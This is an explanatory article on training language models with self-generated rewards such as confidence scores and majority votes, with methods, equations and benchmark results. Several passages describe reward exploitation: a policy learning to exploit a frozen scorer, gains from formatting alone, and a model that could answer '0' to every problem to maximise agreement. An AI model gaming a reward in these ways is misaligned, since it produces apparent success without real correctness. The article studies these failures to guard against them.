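# Self-generated and intrinsic rewards in language model training

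## Where a training reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, each output gets a numerical score called a reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the model, such as from a person's judgment, a reference answer or a suite of software tests. From 2025 on, several research groups trained models on rewards that the models generate themselves, called self-generated rewards. Some of these measure how confident a model is in its output, and some measure how closely its separate attempts agree. Others depend on the model's judgment of its own work, or on its success at tasks that it wrote. The narrower term "intrinsic reward" refers to a reward that depends only on the model's own probabilities or samples, with no outside check of the answer.

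### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes in short units of text called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Together, these probabilities define a distribution over all the replies the model could give to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training. On a maths problem, it is usually a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer.

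Much of the work on self-generated rewards runs on one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters. For each question, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts and collects a reward r for each. It then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

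The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage of rollout i. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. GRPO adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct rollouts more probable and the tokens in the incorrect ones less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so when a rollout reaches the right answer through a faulty step, GRPO reinforces the faulty step too. A clipping rule limits how much a large change in any one token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update.

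GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, about the size of the policy, to predict the expected reward, and GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. This requires more samples, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says such numbers are used because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others for the same prompt.

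This normalisation affects right-or-wrong rewards and confidence rewards differently. With a right-or-wrong reward, if all the rollouts for a question succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the rewards don't push the model in any direction. Confidence scores are rarely equal, so nearly every question yields some rollouts to strengthen and some to weaken, even when all of them are wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also stretches tiny differences in confidence to the same scale as large ones.

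GRPO also includes a penalty for drift. A frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of reinforcement learning, serves as the reference model. The penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and a coefficient β sets its weight. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. For the plain version of this objective, expected reward minus β times the divergence, the best attainable policy has a known form, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, take as the starting point of their analysis:

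p_new(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an output, p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward reweights outputs that the reference model could already produce, and a smaller β allows heavier reweighting. Training moves towards this optimum in small steps.

### People, checkers and the model itself

GRPO does not depend on where the reward comes from. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, an approach that had become familiar through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses and then ranked the model's outputs on other prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model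 to predict which output a contractor would prefer, then used PPO to train the policy to score well under that reward model. Evaluators preferred the outputs of the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. Such a reward model predicts the preferences of particular people, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these people were mostly their own labelers and researchers.

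*Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a short program and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the name still used today. The program checks whether an output matches a known answer or obeys a stated constraint, and returns 10 for success and 0 for failure. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts that could be checked this way. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over a broad set of benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. When the drift penalty was weaker (lower β), the policy moved further from its starting point and its average benchmark score usually fell, even though the reward still came from correct answers.

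Outside checkers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checker as a noisy channel with two error rates, one for rejecting correct answers and one for accepting incorrect ones, and derives corrections to the training update from those rates. Outside checks and self-generated rewards are therefore both fallible, but their errors have different sources. A matching program that rejects an unusual way of writing a fraction does so regardless of the model's confidence in the answer, whereas the errors in a confidence score come from the model itself.

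The most obvious reason to look for another source of reward is cost. A checker scores automatically, but each new task still needs its own answer or test suite, and in specialised fields only experts can write them, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Many fields have no checker at all, since an essay or a conversation can succeed in several incompatible ways. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) add in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that models may eventually do work that people cannot reliably grade, in which case human rankings and human answer keys would both fail.

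This last reason motivates the work but has not yet been tested. Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, without using the solutions. They still needed known answers to measure whether the method worked. Such evidence comes from tasks that people can grade, and how far it carries over to tasks they cannot grade is a separate question.

### What "without external rewards" can mean

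The title of Zhao and colleagues' paper uses one phrase to cover several things. Their method uses no reference answers, but people wrote and selected every problem. Yang and colleagues distinguish the source of the feedback from the source of the tasks, and they note that a program can compute a reward from a reference answer that an expert wrote. Three questions therefore apply to any training method: who writes the task, who supplies the reference answer, and who or what computes the score.

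| Method | Task | Reference answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR in mathematics | People | People | A matching program |
| Confidence reward on human-written problems | People | None | The model's token probabilities |
| Majority vote on test questions | People | The model's most common answer | A matching program |
| A model grading its own essay | Usually people | None | The model, often under human-written criteria |
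| Self-written programs checked by execution | The model | The result of running the code | A program |

Zhao and colleagues use the model's confidence as the reward. They keep GRPO unchanged but replace the correctness check with self-certainty, a measure of how much the model's next-token predictions differ from a uniform distribution.

Majority voting is similar to RLVR. In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which He and colleagues take as their representative intrinsic method, the model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. Ordinary RLVR scores rollouts with the same comparison, but its reference answers don't come from the model's own votes. The questions can even come from the test on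 which researchers will evaluate the model, because TTRL never uses the test's own answers.

When a model grades its own essay, there is no answer key. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method that Yang and colleagues describe, one model writes several responses, scores them, and trains on pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Such methods depend on a generation-verification gap, meaning that the model judges answers better than it produces them. They also depend on people more than the name suggests. Many start from a model already trained on human examples, and many keep human-written prompts and a human-designed format for the verdict, so Yang and colleagues classify them as a boundary case.

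In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, the model invents programming tasks and then attempts them, and a Python interpreter runs the code to check whether each attempt is correct. The reward counts as self-generated because the model sets the tasks, but it is not intrinsic because the interpreter's result does not depend on the probabilities the model assigns.

A model that writes its own training tasks can be scored by an intrinsic signal or an external one. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), one model writes problems in arithmetic, algebra and code as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. The solver's reward comes either from agreement among its answers or from external verification. The paper warns that without any external grounding, a model can reinforce its own errors. This risk comes from the scoring, so having humans write the tasks does not remove it.

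Researchers disagree about which rewards count as intrinsic and which as external. Zhao et al. call a signal intrinsic if it derives from the model's internal state or computation, which includes a model's verdict on its own answer. He et al. use the word only for confidence and agreement. They class program execution and proof checking as external, along with self-verification, where the model checks candidate answers itself. For this reason, they count DeepSeekMath-V2, a theorem-proving model trained with a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, as external. Yang et al. put the same system among methods whose standards come from people. In older reinforcement learning research, an intrinsic reward is a bonus for curiosity or novelty. Yang et al. note that such a bonus can work against a confidence reward, because it pushes the policy towards unfamiliar states, while confidence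 concentrates probability on what is already likely. A result about "intrinsic rewards" in one paper may therefore not apply to everything another paper calls intrinsic.

### Roots before 2025

The signals are older than their use as rewards. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, trained classifiers partly on unlabelled examples by favouring confident, low-entropy predictions. They showed that self-training, where a classifier adopts its own confident guesses as labels, is a special case. The gain depended on well-separated classes. They used labelled examples to tune the weight of the confidence term, and when they built a problem in which the unlabelled data carried no useful information, this tuning pushed the weight close to zero, a safeguard that is unavailable when training without any labels.

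*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced voting to language modelling. It sampled many lines of reasoning and kept the most common answer, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. This did not change the model itself. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) then fine-tuned a 540-billion-parameter model on its own solutions, selected by such voting, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% without any reference answers. The methods of 2025 used these signals in reinforcement learning, where the model that supplies the score changes with every update.

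## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

A language model already computes a probability for every possible next token, so a confidence score takes almost no extra computation. Researchers can also use it for tasks such as programming, because it doesn't require finding a final answer in the text, as a majority vote does. "Confidence" has several definitions, but these do not always favour the same outputs.

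### Measuring confidence

Let an output y consist of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, and let pₜ(v) be the probability the model assigns to token v at step t. Logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats.

Self-certainty is the measure that Zhao and colleagues use in their method, Intuitor. It is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution:

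self-certainty(y) = −(1 / (T·V)) · Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))

Its value is zero when every token is equally likely, and it has no upper limit.

Entropy is the more familiar measure. At step t it is

H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)

and it is zero when a single token has all the probability, so a confidence reward uses its negative. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, sum the negative entropies over the whole output, a method they call EM-RL-token. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, average them in a method called RENT. The difference affects length. An extra token can never raise the sum, which favours short outputs, but it can raise the average if it is easy to predict.

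EM-RL-sequence, also from Agarwal and colleagues, rewards the log-probability of the tokens that the model actually produced:

log p(y) = Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

One confidence reward is the log-probability the model assigned to its own sampled output. This reward ignores how the model spread the remaining probability over the tokens it didn't choose. Its average over many samples approaches the negative entropy of the model's distribution over whole outputs.

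Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, drop the logarithm and use the raw sequence probability p(y). Their method, RLSC, maximises its expected value:

E[p(y)] = Σ_y p(y)²

This is the probability that two independent samples are identical, token for token, so two solutions that reach the same answer by different routes don't count as a match.

Finally, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, measure the gap between the two most likely tokens. Their method, RLSF, averages this gap over only the M tokens of the final answer:

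gap = (1/M) · Σ (highest probability − second-highest probability)

These measures can disagree even with a vocabulary of four tokens. An example is a model that puts most of its probability on one token, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), compared with a model that splits nearly all of it evenly between two, (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001).

| Measure | Method | Clear favourite | Torn between two |
|---|---|---|---|
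| Self-certainty (higher is more confident) | Intuitor | 2.08 | 3.57 |
| Entropy in nats (lower is more confident) | EM-RL-token, RENT | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Log-probability of a most likely token | EM-RL-sequence | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Expected probability of the sampled token | RLSC | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Gap between the top two | RLSF | 0.96 | 0 |

Every measure except self-certainty ranks the distribution with a clear favourite as more confident. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly measures how little probability the model gives the unlikely ones. Each token at 0.0001 contributes 7.82 to the sum before division by four, while each token at 0.01 contributes only 3.22. In a real vocabulary, such as Qwen2.5's of about 150,000 tokens, the leading candidates account for a tiny share of the terms. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe Intuitor as "mode-seeking" and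 RENT as "mode-covering", which is hard to reconcile with this example, since entropy, RENT's measure, is the one that prefers a single peak.

### Intuitor

Intuitor replaces GRPO's correctness score with self-certainty. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem, and their self-certainty scores are 16.0, 16.2, 16.4 and 17.4. The mean is 16.5 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so the advantages are about −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and +1.67. GRPO then makes the last solution more probable, whether or not its answer is right.

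The score here only weights solutions that the model has already written. When Zhao and colleagues instead raised self-certainty directly by gradient descent, accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed. They compute the score with the current policy because the policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer.

Their main experiments started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models without instruction tuning. The team trained each on the 7,500 MATH problems, with seven solutions per problem and 128 problems per update, which amounts to one pass through the data in 58 updates. They also trained the same models with ordinary GRPO and reference answers. For the 3B model, the fractions correct were:

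| Test | Before training | GRPO with reference answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.673 | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 0.544 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.153 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.236 | 0.341 | 0.416 |

On MATH500, which contains the kind of problem Intuitor was trained on, Intuitor achieved about three-quarters of the gain that GRPO got from reference answers. After ten updates, Intuitor had already reached an accuracy of 0.618, slightly above its final score, while GRPO was at 0.596.

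The more surprising claim is that a confidence reward on maths problems transfers to programming better than a correctness reward does. On LiveCodeBench, the evidence for this comes mostly from the 3B model, whose score depends on the drift penalty β. It scored 0.153 with β = 0.005 and 0.130 with β = 0.01. With β = 0.0001 or no penalty it scored 0.090 and 0.081, both below the untrained model. The paper's main text gives β = 0.005 as the default, but its appendix lists 0.0005 for the same runs. The advantage disappears in larger models, where Intuitor scored 0.190 against GRPO's 0.200 at 7B and 0.300 against 0.296 at 14B.

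The evidence from CRUXEval-O is stronger. The 3B model trained with Intuitor beat GRPO's 0.341 at all four settings of β. Intuitor also led at 7B (0.574 against 0.538) and 14B (0.560 against 0.520), although it trailed at 1.5B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward encourages models to reason in words before they answer. Their sample outputs fit this, but a simpler explanation for some of the difference may be whether a model attempts the task at all. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the GRPO-trained model returned only the placeholder comment from the template, while the Intuitor model wrote out a plan and a program.

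Confidence and correctness rewards can also work in sequence. The 3B model scored 0.672 on MATH500 after one pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of GRPO, compared with 0.644 after two passes of GRPO. Averaging the two kinds of advantage within a single run gave 0.632, slightly worse than GRPO alone.

### Minimising entropy

Agarwal and colleagues tested three ways to lower a model's entropy. EM-FT samples outputs from the model and fine-tunes it to lower the entropy at each step of those outputs. EM-RL uses negative entropy as a reward, which makes low-entropy outputs more probable without directly sharpening the distribution at each step. EM-INF lowers the entropy while the model is generating text, without changing its weights.

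For the two training methods, the team used 35,000 maths prompts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 25,000 programming prompts with Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a model already fine-tuned on examples. On five maths benchmarks, the average score rose from 24.9% to 40.2% with EM-FT, 41.6% with EM-RL-sequence and 42.9% with EM-RL-token. GRPO with correct answers reached 42.1%, and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others, reached 43.9%. In programming, EM-RL-token raised the average from 22.3% to 27.0%, between GRPO (25.4%) and RLOO (27.5%), while EM-FT barely changed it. The reward used no labels, but the team chose when to stop each reinforcement learning run by its performance on a validation set. If the team measured performance by accuracy, as is usual, known answers still influenced the result.

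EM-INF works on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Before sampling each token, it runs 5 to 15 rounds of gradient descent on the logits to reduce their entropy, stopping at a fixed floor. The most likely token always remains the most likely, so the effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature, although EM-INF can also reorder the less likely tokens. On full problems from SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 4.6% to 10.7%, ahead of GPT-4o's 9.2%. Each problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the lead over GPT-4o is one problem. On the easier subproblems, GPT-4o remained well ahead, with 35.4% against 27.1% for Qwen with EM-INF.

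Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on a wider range of models, six instruction-tuned ones from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They trained each model separately on each of five benchmarks, using GRPO. Except on GSM8K, the training questions were also the test questions, though the models never saw the answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 0.762 to 0.823 on MATH500 and from 0.110 to 0.270 on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

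A model can gain points on such tests by simply putting its answer in the expected format. To check for this, the team also trained models with a reward for correct formatting alone. With that reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.774 on MATH500 and 0.156 on AIME, well below its scores with RENT. On GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate training questions, RENT beat the format reward on only three of the six models, though most of the six had little room to improve there.

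The two groups got opposite results when they compared entropy with self-certainty. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested both on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found average scores of 0.577 for RENT (entropy) and 0.555 for Intuitor (self-certainty), with most of the difference coming from AIME. Zhao and colleagues found that the two rewards led to similar peak performance on Qwen2.5-3B, but the entropy-trained model then declined. These results don't establish which measure is better, because the models, training data and run lengths all differed.

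### Sequence probability and answer confidence

RLSC uses even less data. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for only 10 or 20 steps on AIME 2024 questions, with 16 samples per question. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. On the same AIME questions it had trained on, its accuracy rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, or from four questions to eight. The 1.5B model also improved on most tests but fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the original model "often fails to function properly" under their evaluation, which makes the size of these gains hard to interpret.

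There is also a gap between RLSC's objective and the way it trains. In theory, each sample's weight in the update is its probability under the old model, p_old(y). In practice, Li and colleagues found that training went better when they added a constant α to that probability, for example 0.1:

loss = −Σ_y (p_old(y) + α) · log p(y)

α largely determines the weight of a long solution. If the tokens of a 300-token solution have a typical probability of 0.95, the whole sequence has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. This is negligible compared with an α of 0.1, so long solutions all receive nearly the same weight however confident the model is in them. The gains may therefore come less from the confidence objective than its derivation suggests.

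RLSF uses a model's confidence to build preferences. It takes the model's ten most likely first tokens for a question and extends each into a full solution by always choosing the most likely next token. It ranks the ten solutions by confidence, measured as the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer. Van Niekerk and colleagues train a reward model on these rankings and optimise the policy against it with PPO, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The confidence scores come from a frozen model, so they don't change as the policy learns.

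On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-7B model from 53.7% to 58.6%, and of Gemma 2 2B from 85.6% to 88.1%. Choosing the most confident of the ten solutions, with no training, gave 58.5% and 89.2%. RLSF thus mainly saves computation when the model is used, since the trained model needs to write only one solution. Van Niekerk and colleagues also aimed to improve calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. The average mismatch on GSM8K fell slightly for Qwen, from 42.9 to 41.9 points, but rose slightly for Gemma, from 12.2 to 12.5.

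RLSF assumes that the answer tokens are the right place to measure confidence. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this assumption for entropy-based confidence. On three datasets, they measured how well confidence in different parts of a response correlated with accuracy before training. Confidence in the last portion of the response correlated with accuracy much better than confidence in the first, but confidence in the final answer tokens alone correlated poorly. The preceding reasoning may make the answer easy to predict even when it is wrong.

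### From confidence to correctness

All these methods assume that confident outputs are more often correct, so training a model to be more confident should also make it correct more often. Agarwal and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and limit it to models that are already reasonably capable.

The premise that confidence goes with correctness can hold across questions or among solutions to the same question. A model may be confident and right on easy questions, and hesitant and wrong on hard ones. This produces a strong correlation across questions, but GRPO can't use it because it only compares solutions to the same question. For GRPO, it matters whether the more confident solutions to a question are right more often than the less confident ones. Zhao and colleagues motivate Intuitor partly with the observation that models are less confident on difficult problems, which is evidence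 of a correlation across questions. They also cite earlier work in which self-certainty helped to pick good answers from several candidates, which is evidence of a correlation among solutions to the same question.

Even the right kind of correlation between confidence and accuracy, if measured before the model is rewarded for confidence, doesn't guarantee that raising confidence will raise accuracy. A model can become more confident by reasoning more carefully, but also by repeating phrases whose continuation is easy to predict. If the model rarely repeats itself before training, the correlation will look good. But training rewards both behaviors equally, so it can make repetition common.

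Training curves alone can't show whether rising confidence causes rising accuracy. Prabhudesai and colleagues show the two rising together under RENT, but Zhao and colleagues found that GRPO with reference answers also raised self-certainty, so confidence can be a by-product of learning as well as a cause of it. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, examines a case where a training term that raises entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 by about 25%. Agarwal and colleagues note that this kind of training eventually collapses. Still, if raising entropy and lowering it can both produce an early gain, the gain alone is weak evidence that increased confidence caused it.

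Checking the correlation again after training gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared the self-certainty of correct and incorrect answers on MATH500 and found the clearest separation in the model trained with Intuitor, even though its overall confidence had risen. In that run, self-certainty was still correlated with correctness after optimisation. But they warn that self-certainty does not guarantee correctness, and that training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

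Rewarding confidence helps little when a model's confidence is only weakly linked to correctness. Agarwal and colleagues applied EM-RL-token to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its MATH500 score rose only from 40.6% to 41.0%, while RLOO with correct answers raised it to 52.0%. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on predicting a particular person's values from statements about that person. Accuracy started at 65.9%, and none of their entropy methods raised it above 66.3%. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence could make RENT "fail catastrophically".

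## Rewarding agreement among a model's samples

An agreement reward gives a solution a higher score when the model's other attempts at the same question end in the same answer. Because it compares final answers, rather than using the solution's own token probabilities as a confidence reward does, the model can be unsure of its wording throughout and still receive the full reward if its attempts reach the same answer.

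### Majority voting in TTRL

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the majority-vote method described earlier. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and their most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of these solutions, rewarding those whose answers match the pseudo-label. When training returns to the question, the updated model writes 64 new solutions, which determine a new pseudo-label.

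Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem. Five end in 36, two in 48 and one in 54. The pseudo-label is 36, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO therefore gives the five matching solutions an advantage of about +0.77 and the other three about −1.29. If the correct answer is 54, this update makes the only correct solution less likely, with the same negative advantage as the two that ended in 48. If all eight solutions had agreed, the question would have had no effect on the model, even if the shared answer was wrong.

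Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark and then tested it on the same questions. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers before and after training, averaged over 16 samples per question. AMC is another American mathematics competition, easier than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
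| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains depend on what the model can already do. Mistral-Nemo, which started at 0.8% on AIME, fell to zero after training. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500 raised accuracy by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others, so the model was not just memorising the answers it had voted for.

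Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, later ran TTRL on five instruction-tuned models and six benchmarks. They fixed the amount of training in advance and reported the final score, not the best score during training. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 runs and fell in four, and the other three collapsed before the end. Some gains were smaller than those Zuo and colleagues found. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 74.0% to 79.5%, whereas the version without instruction tuning had gone from 60.5% to 80.5% in the original experiments.

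Self-rewarded training (SRT) also rewards agreement with the majority. Co-rewarding is a variant that compares answers across different versions of a question.

### Passing the first majority vote

Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL can raise a model's accuracy above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. Voting improves accuracy even without training, and a model that learned to reproduce the original votes perfectly would only match their accuracy. After training on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on single solutions was more than 20 percentage points higher than the original model's majority-vote accuracy over 16 solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also exceeded its original majority-vote accuracy over 64 solutions on every benchmark in the comparison.

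This could hardly happen if the model were trained on each question in isolation. The reward raises the probability of every solution that ends in the leading answer and lowers the rest, so a wrong answer with a clear lead would extend its lead. But all the questions share one set of weights, so training on questions where the vote is correct may strengthen a method that other questions also need. Suppose three of eight solutions to a question are right and four agree on the same wrong answer. If training on other questions puts the right answer ahead by four to three, the next vote produces a correct pseudo-label, and training starts to reward the right answer. A label fixed at the start would have kept rewarding the wrong answer. The same process can also turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

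Wang and colleagues looked for this effect directly by listing the MATH-500 questions that a model's majority vote got right at the start and following them through training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eventually solved about 90% of them, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct nearly all. Both models also solved some questions outside the list, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to reasoning that carries over between related questions. The initial vote therefore doesn't strictly limit which questions a model can come to solve, though they describe such new solutions as occasional. They used instruction-tuned models to keep formatting problems out of the results, while the 20-point margin came from a model without such tuning.

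### Soft votes and clusters of meaning

TTRL's hard vote gives the most common answer the same reward whether it wins narrowly or unanimously, and gives the runner-up nothing. A soft vote instead rewards each solution with the share of samples that agree with it. In the example above, the rewards are 0.625 for the solutions ending in 36, 0.25 for those ending in 48 and 0.125 for the one ending in 54. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are about +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. The soft vote penalises the runner-up less than the hard vote does, but penalises the lone answer more. The two methods differ most when there is no clear winner. If the eight solutions split three, three and two, a hard vote must pick one of the two leading answers by an arbitrary rule, while a soft vote gives both an advantage of +0.58.

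Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, use this reward in a method called EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization). EMPO groups a model's outputs into clusters with the same meaning, so that it can count answers that differ only in wording as one. With G outputs, the probability of cluster c is its share of the outputs, and the spread over clusters is the semantic entropy:

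p(c) = (number of outputs in c) / G

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

Each output's reward is p(c) for its cluster, so the average reward is Σ p(c)², roughly the chance that two outputs mean the same thing. This average resembles RLSC's objective, but it measures agreement in meaning instead of exact wording.

For mathematics, Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions and used text-matching rules to form the clusters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. The training questions were separate from the test questions, unlike in TTRL's main experiments.

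A model can maximise any reward for agreement by giving the same answer to every question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem. EMPO tries to prevent such shortcuts by training only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. It excludes questions above the upper threshold because the answers are too scattered to trust, and those below the lower one because further training risks overconfidence.

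CoVo, a method by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, instead bases its reward on the steps within each solution. At each step, it measures how likely each of the sampled final answers is under the model. It rewards solutions whose steps favour their own final answer early and consistently. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% with CoVo and 51.8% with GRPO using reference answers.

### Whether agreement signals truth

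The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions: there are two options, every voter picks one, all voters have the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and they vote independently. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

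Independence means that, once the correct answer is fixed, one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Samples from one model break this condition because they come from the same weights and so share gaps in knowledge. If one solution relies on a misreading of an ambiguous phrase, the others probably will too. Dietrich and List raise the same problem for juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. The theorem requires the defendant's guilt or innocence to be the latest common cause of the jurors' votes, but the evidence they share is a later one.

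Considering one question at a time restores independence, because each sample is a separate random draw given the question and the weights. But then the model must be right more than half the time on that question, and on hard questions it isn't. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that this tension between independence and competence affects most jury theorems.

*Odds Law* (2026) calculates the cost of shared errors. If voters share some cause S, and each is right with probability p(S), the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half, however many voters there are. The paper also estimates how many independent votes n correlated ones are worth, given a correlation γ between them:

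effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With a correlation of 0.1, TTRL's 64 votes would be worth about nine, and no number of votes could be worth more than ten.

Shared errors also make unanimous agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, about once in 66. Real models share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language-model judges was worth only two independent votes. Samples from a single model have even more in common than samples from different models.

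Voting is better suited to open-answer mathematics than to the theorem's two-option questions, because the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model is right 20% of the time, the right answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers are spread across many values. Even so, when Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote was right for only 37% of the questions. However, a wrong label still gives the correct reward of zero to wrong answers that don't match it.

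### Errors that more samples can and can't remove

Wang and colleagues split the errors of a majority vote into two parts. They start from the model's true majority, the answer it would give most often if it could write unlimited solutions. One error is bias: the true majority is itself wrong. The other is noise: a limited sample happens to produce a different majority. In a simplified setting with two possible answers, the probability of a wrong pseudo-label is

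U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

where B is 1 if the true majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the probability that the sampled majority differs from the true one. If m is the number of samples and ρ is the probability that a single solution is right, then

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

so the noise shrinks rapidly as m grows. What this does to the label depends on the bias. When ρ is 0.6, going from five samples to 101 cuts the chance of a wrong label from 32% to about 2%. When ρ is 0.4, the same increase raises it from 68% to about 98%. Averaged over many questions, the error rate approaches the share of questions on which the model's true majority is wrong. The votes alone can't generally identify those questions, because a wrong majority can be as decisive as a right one.

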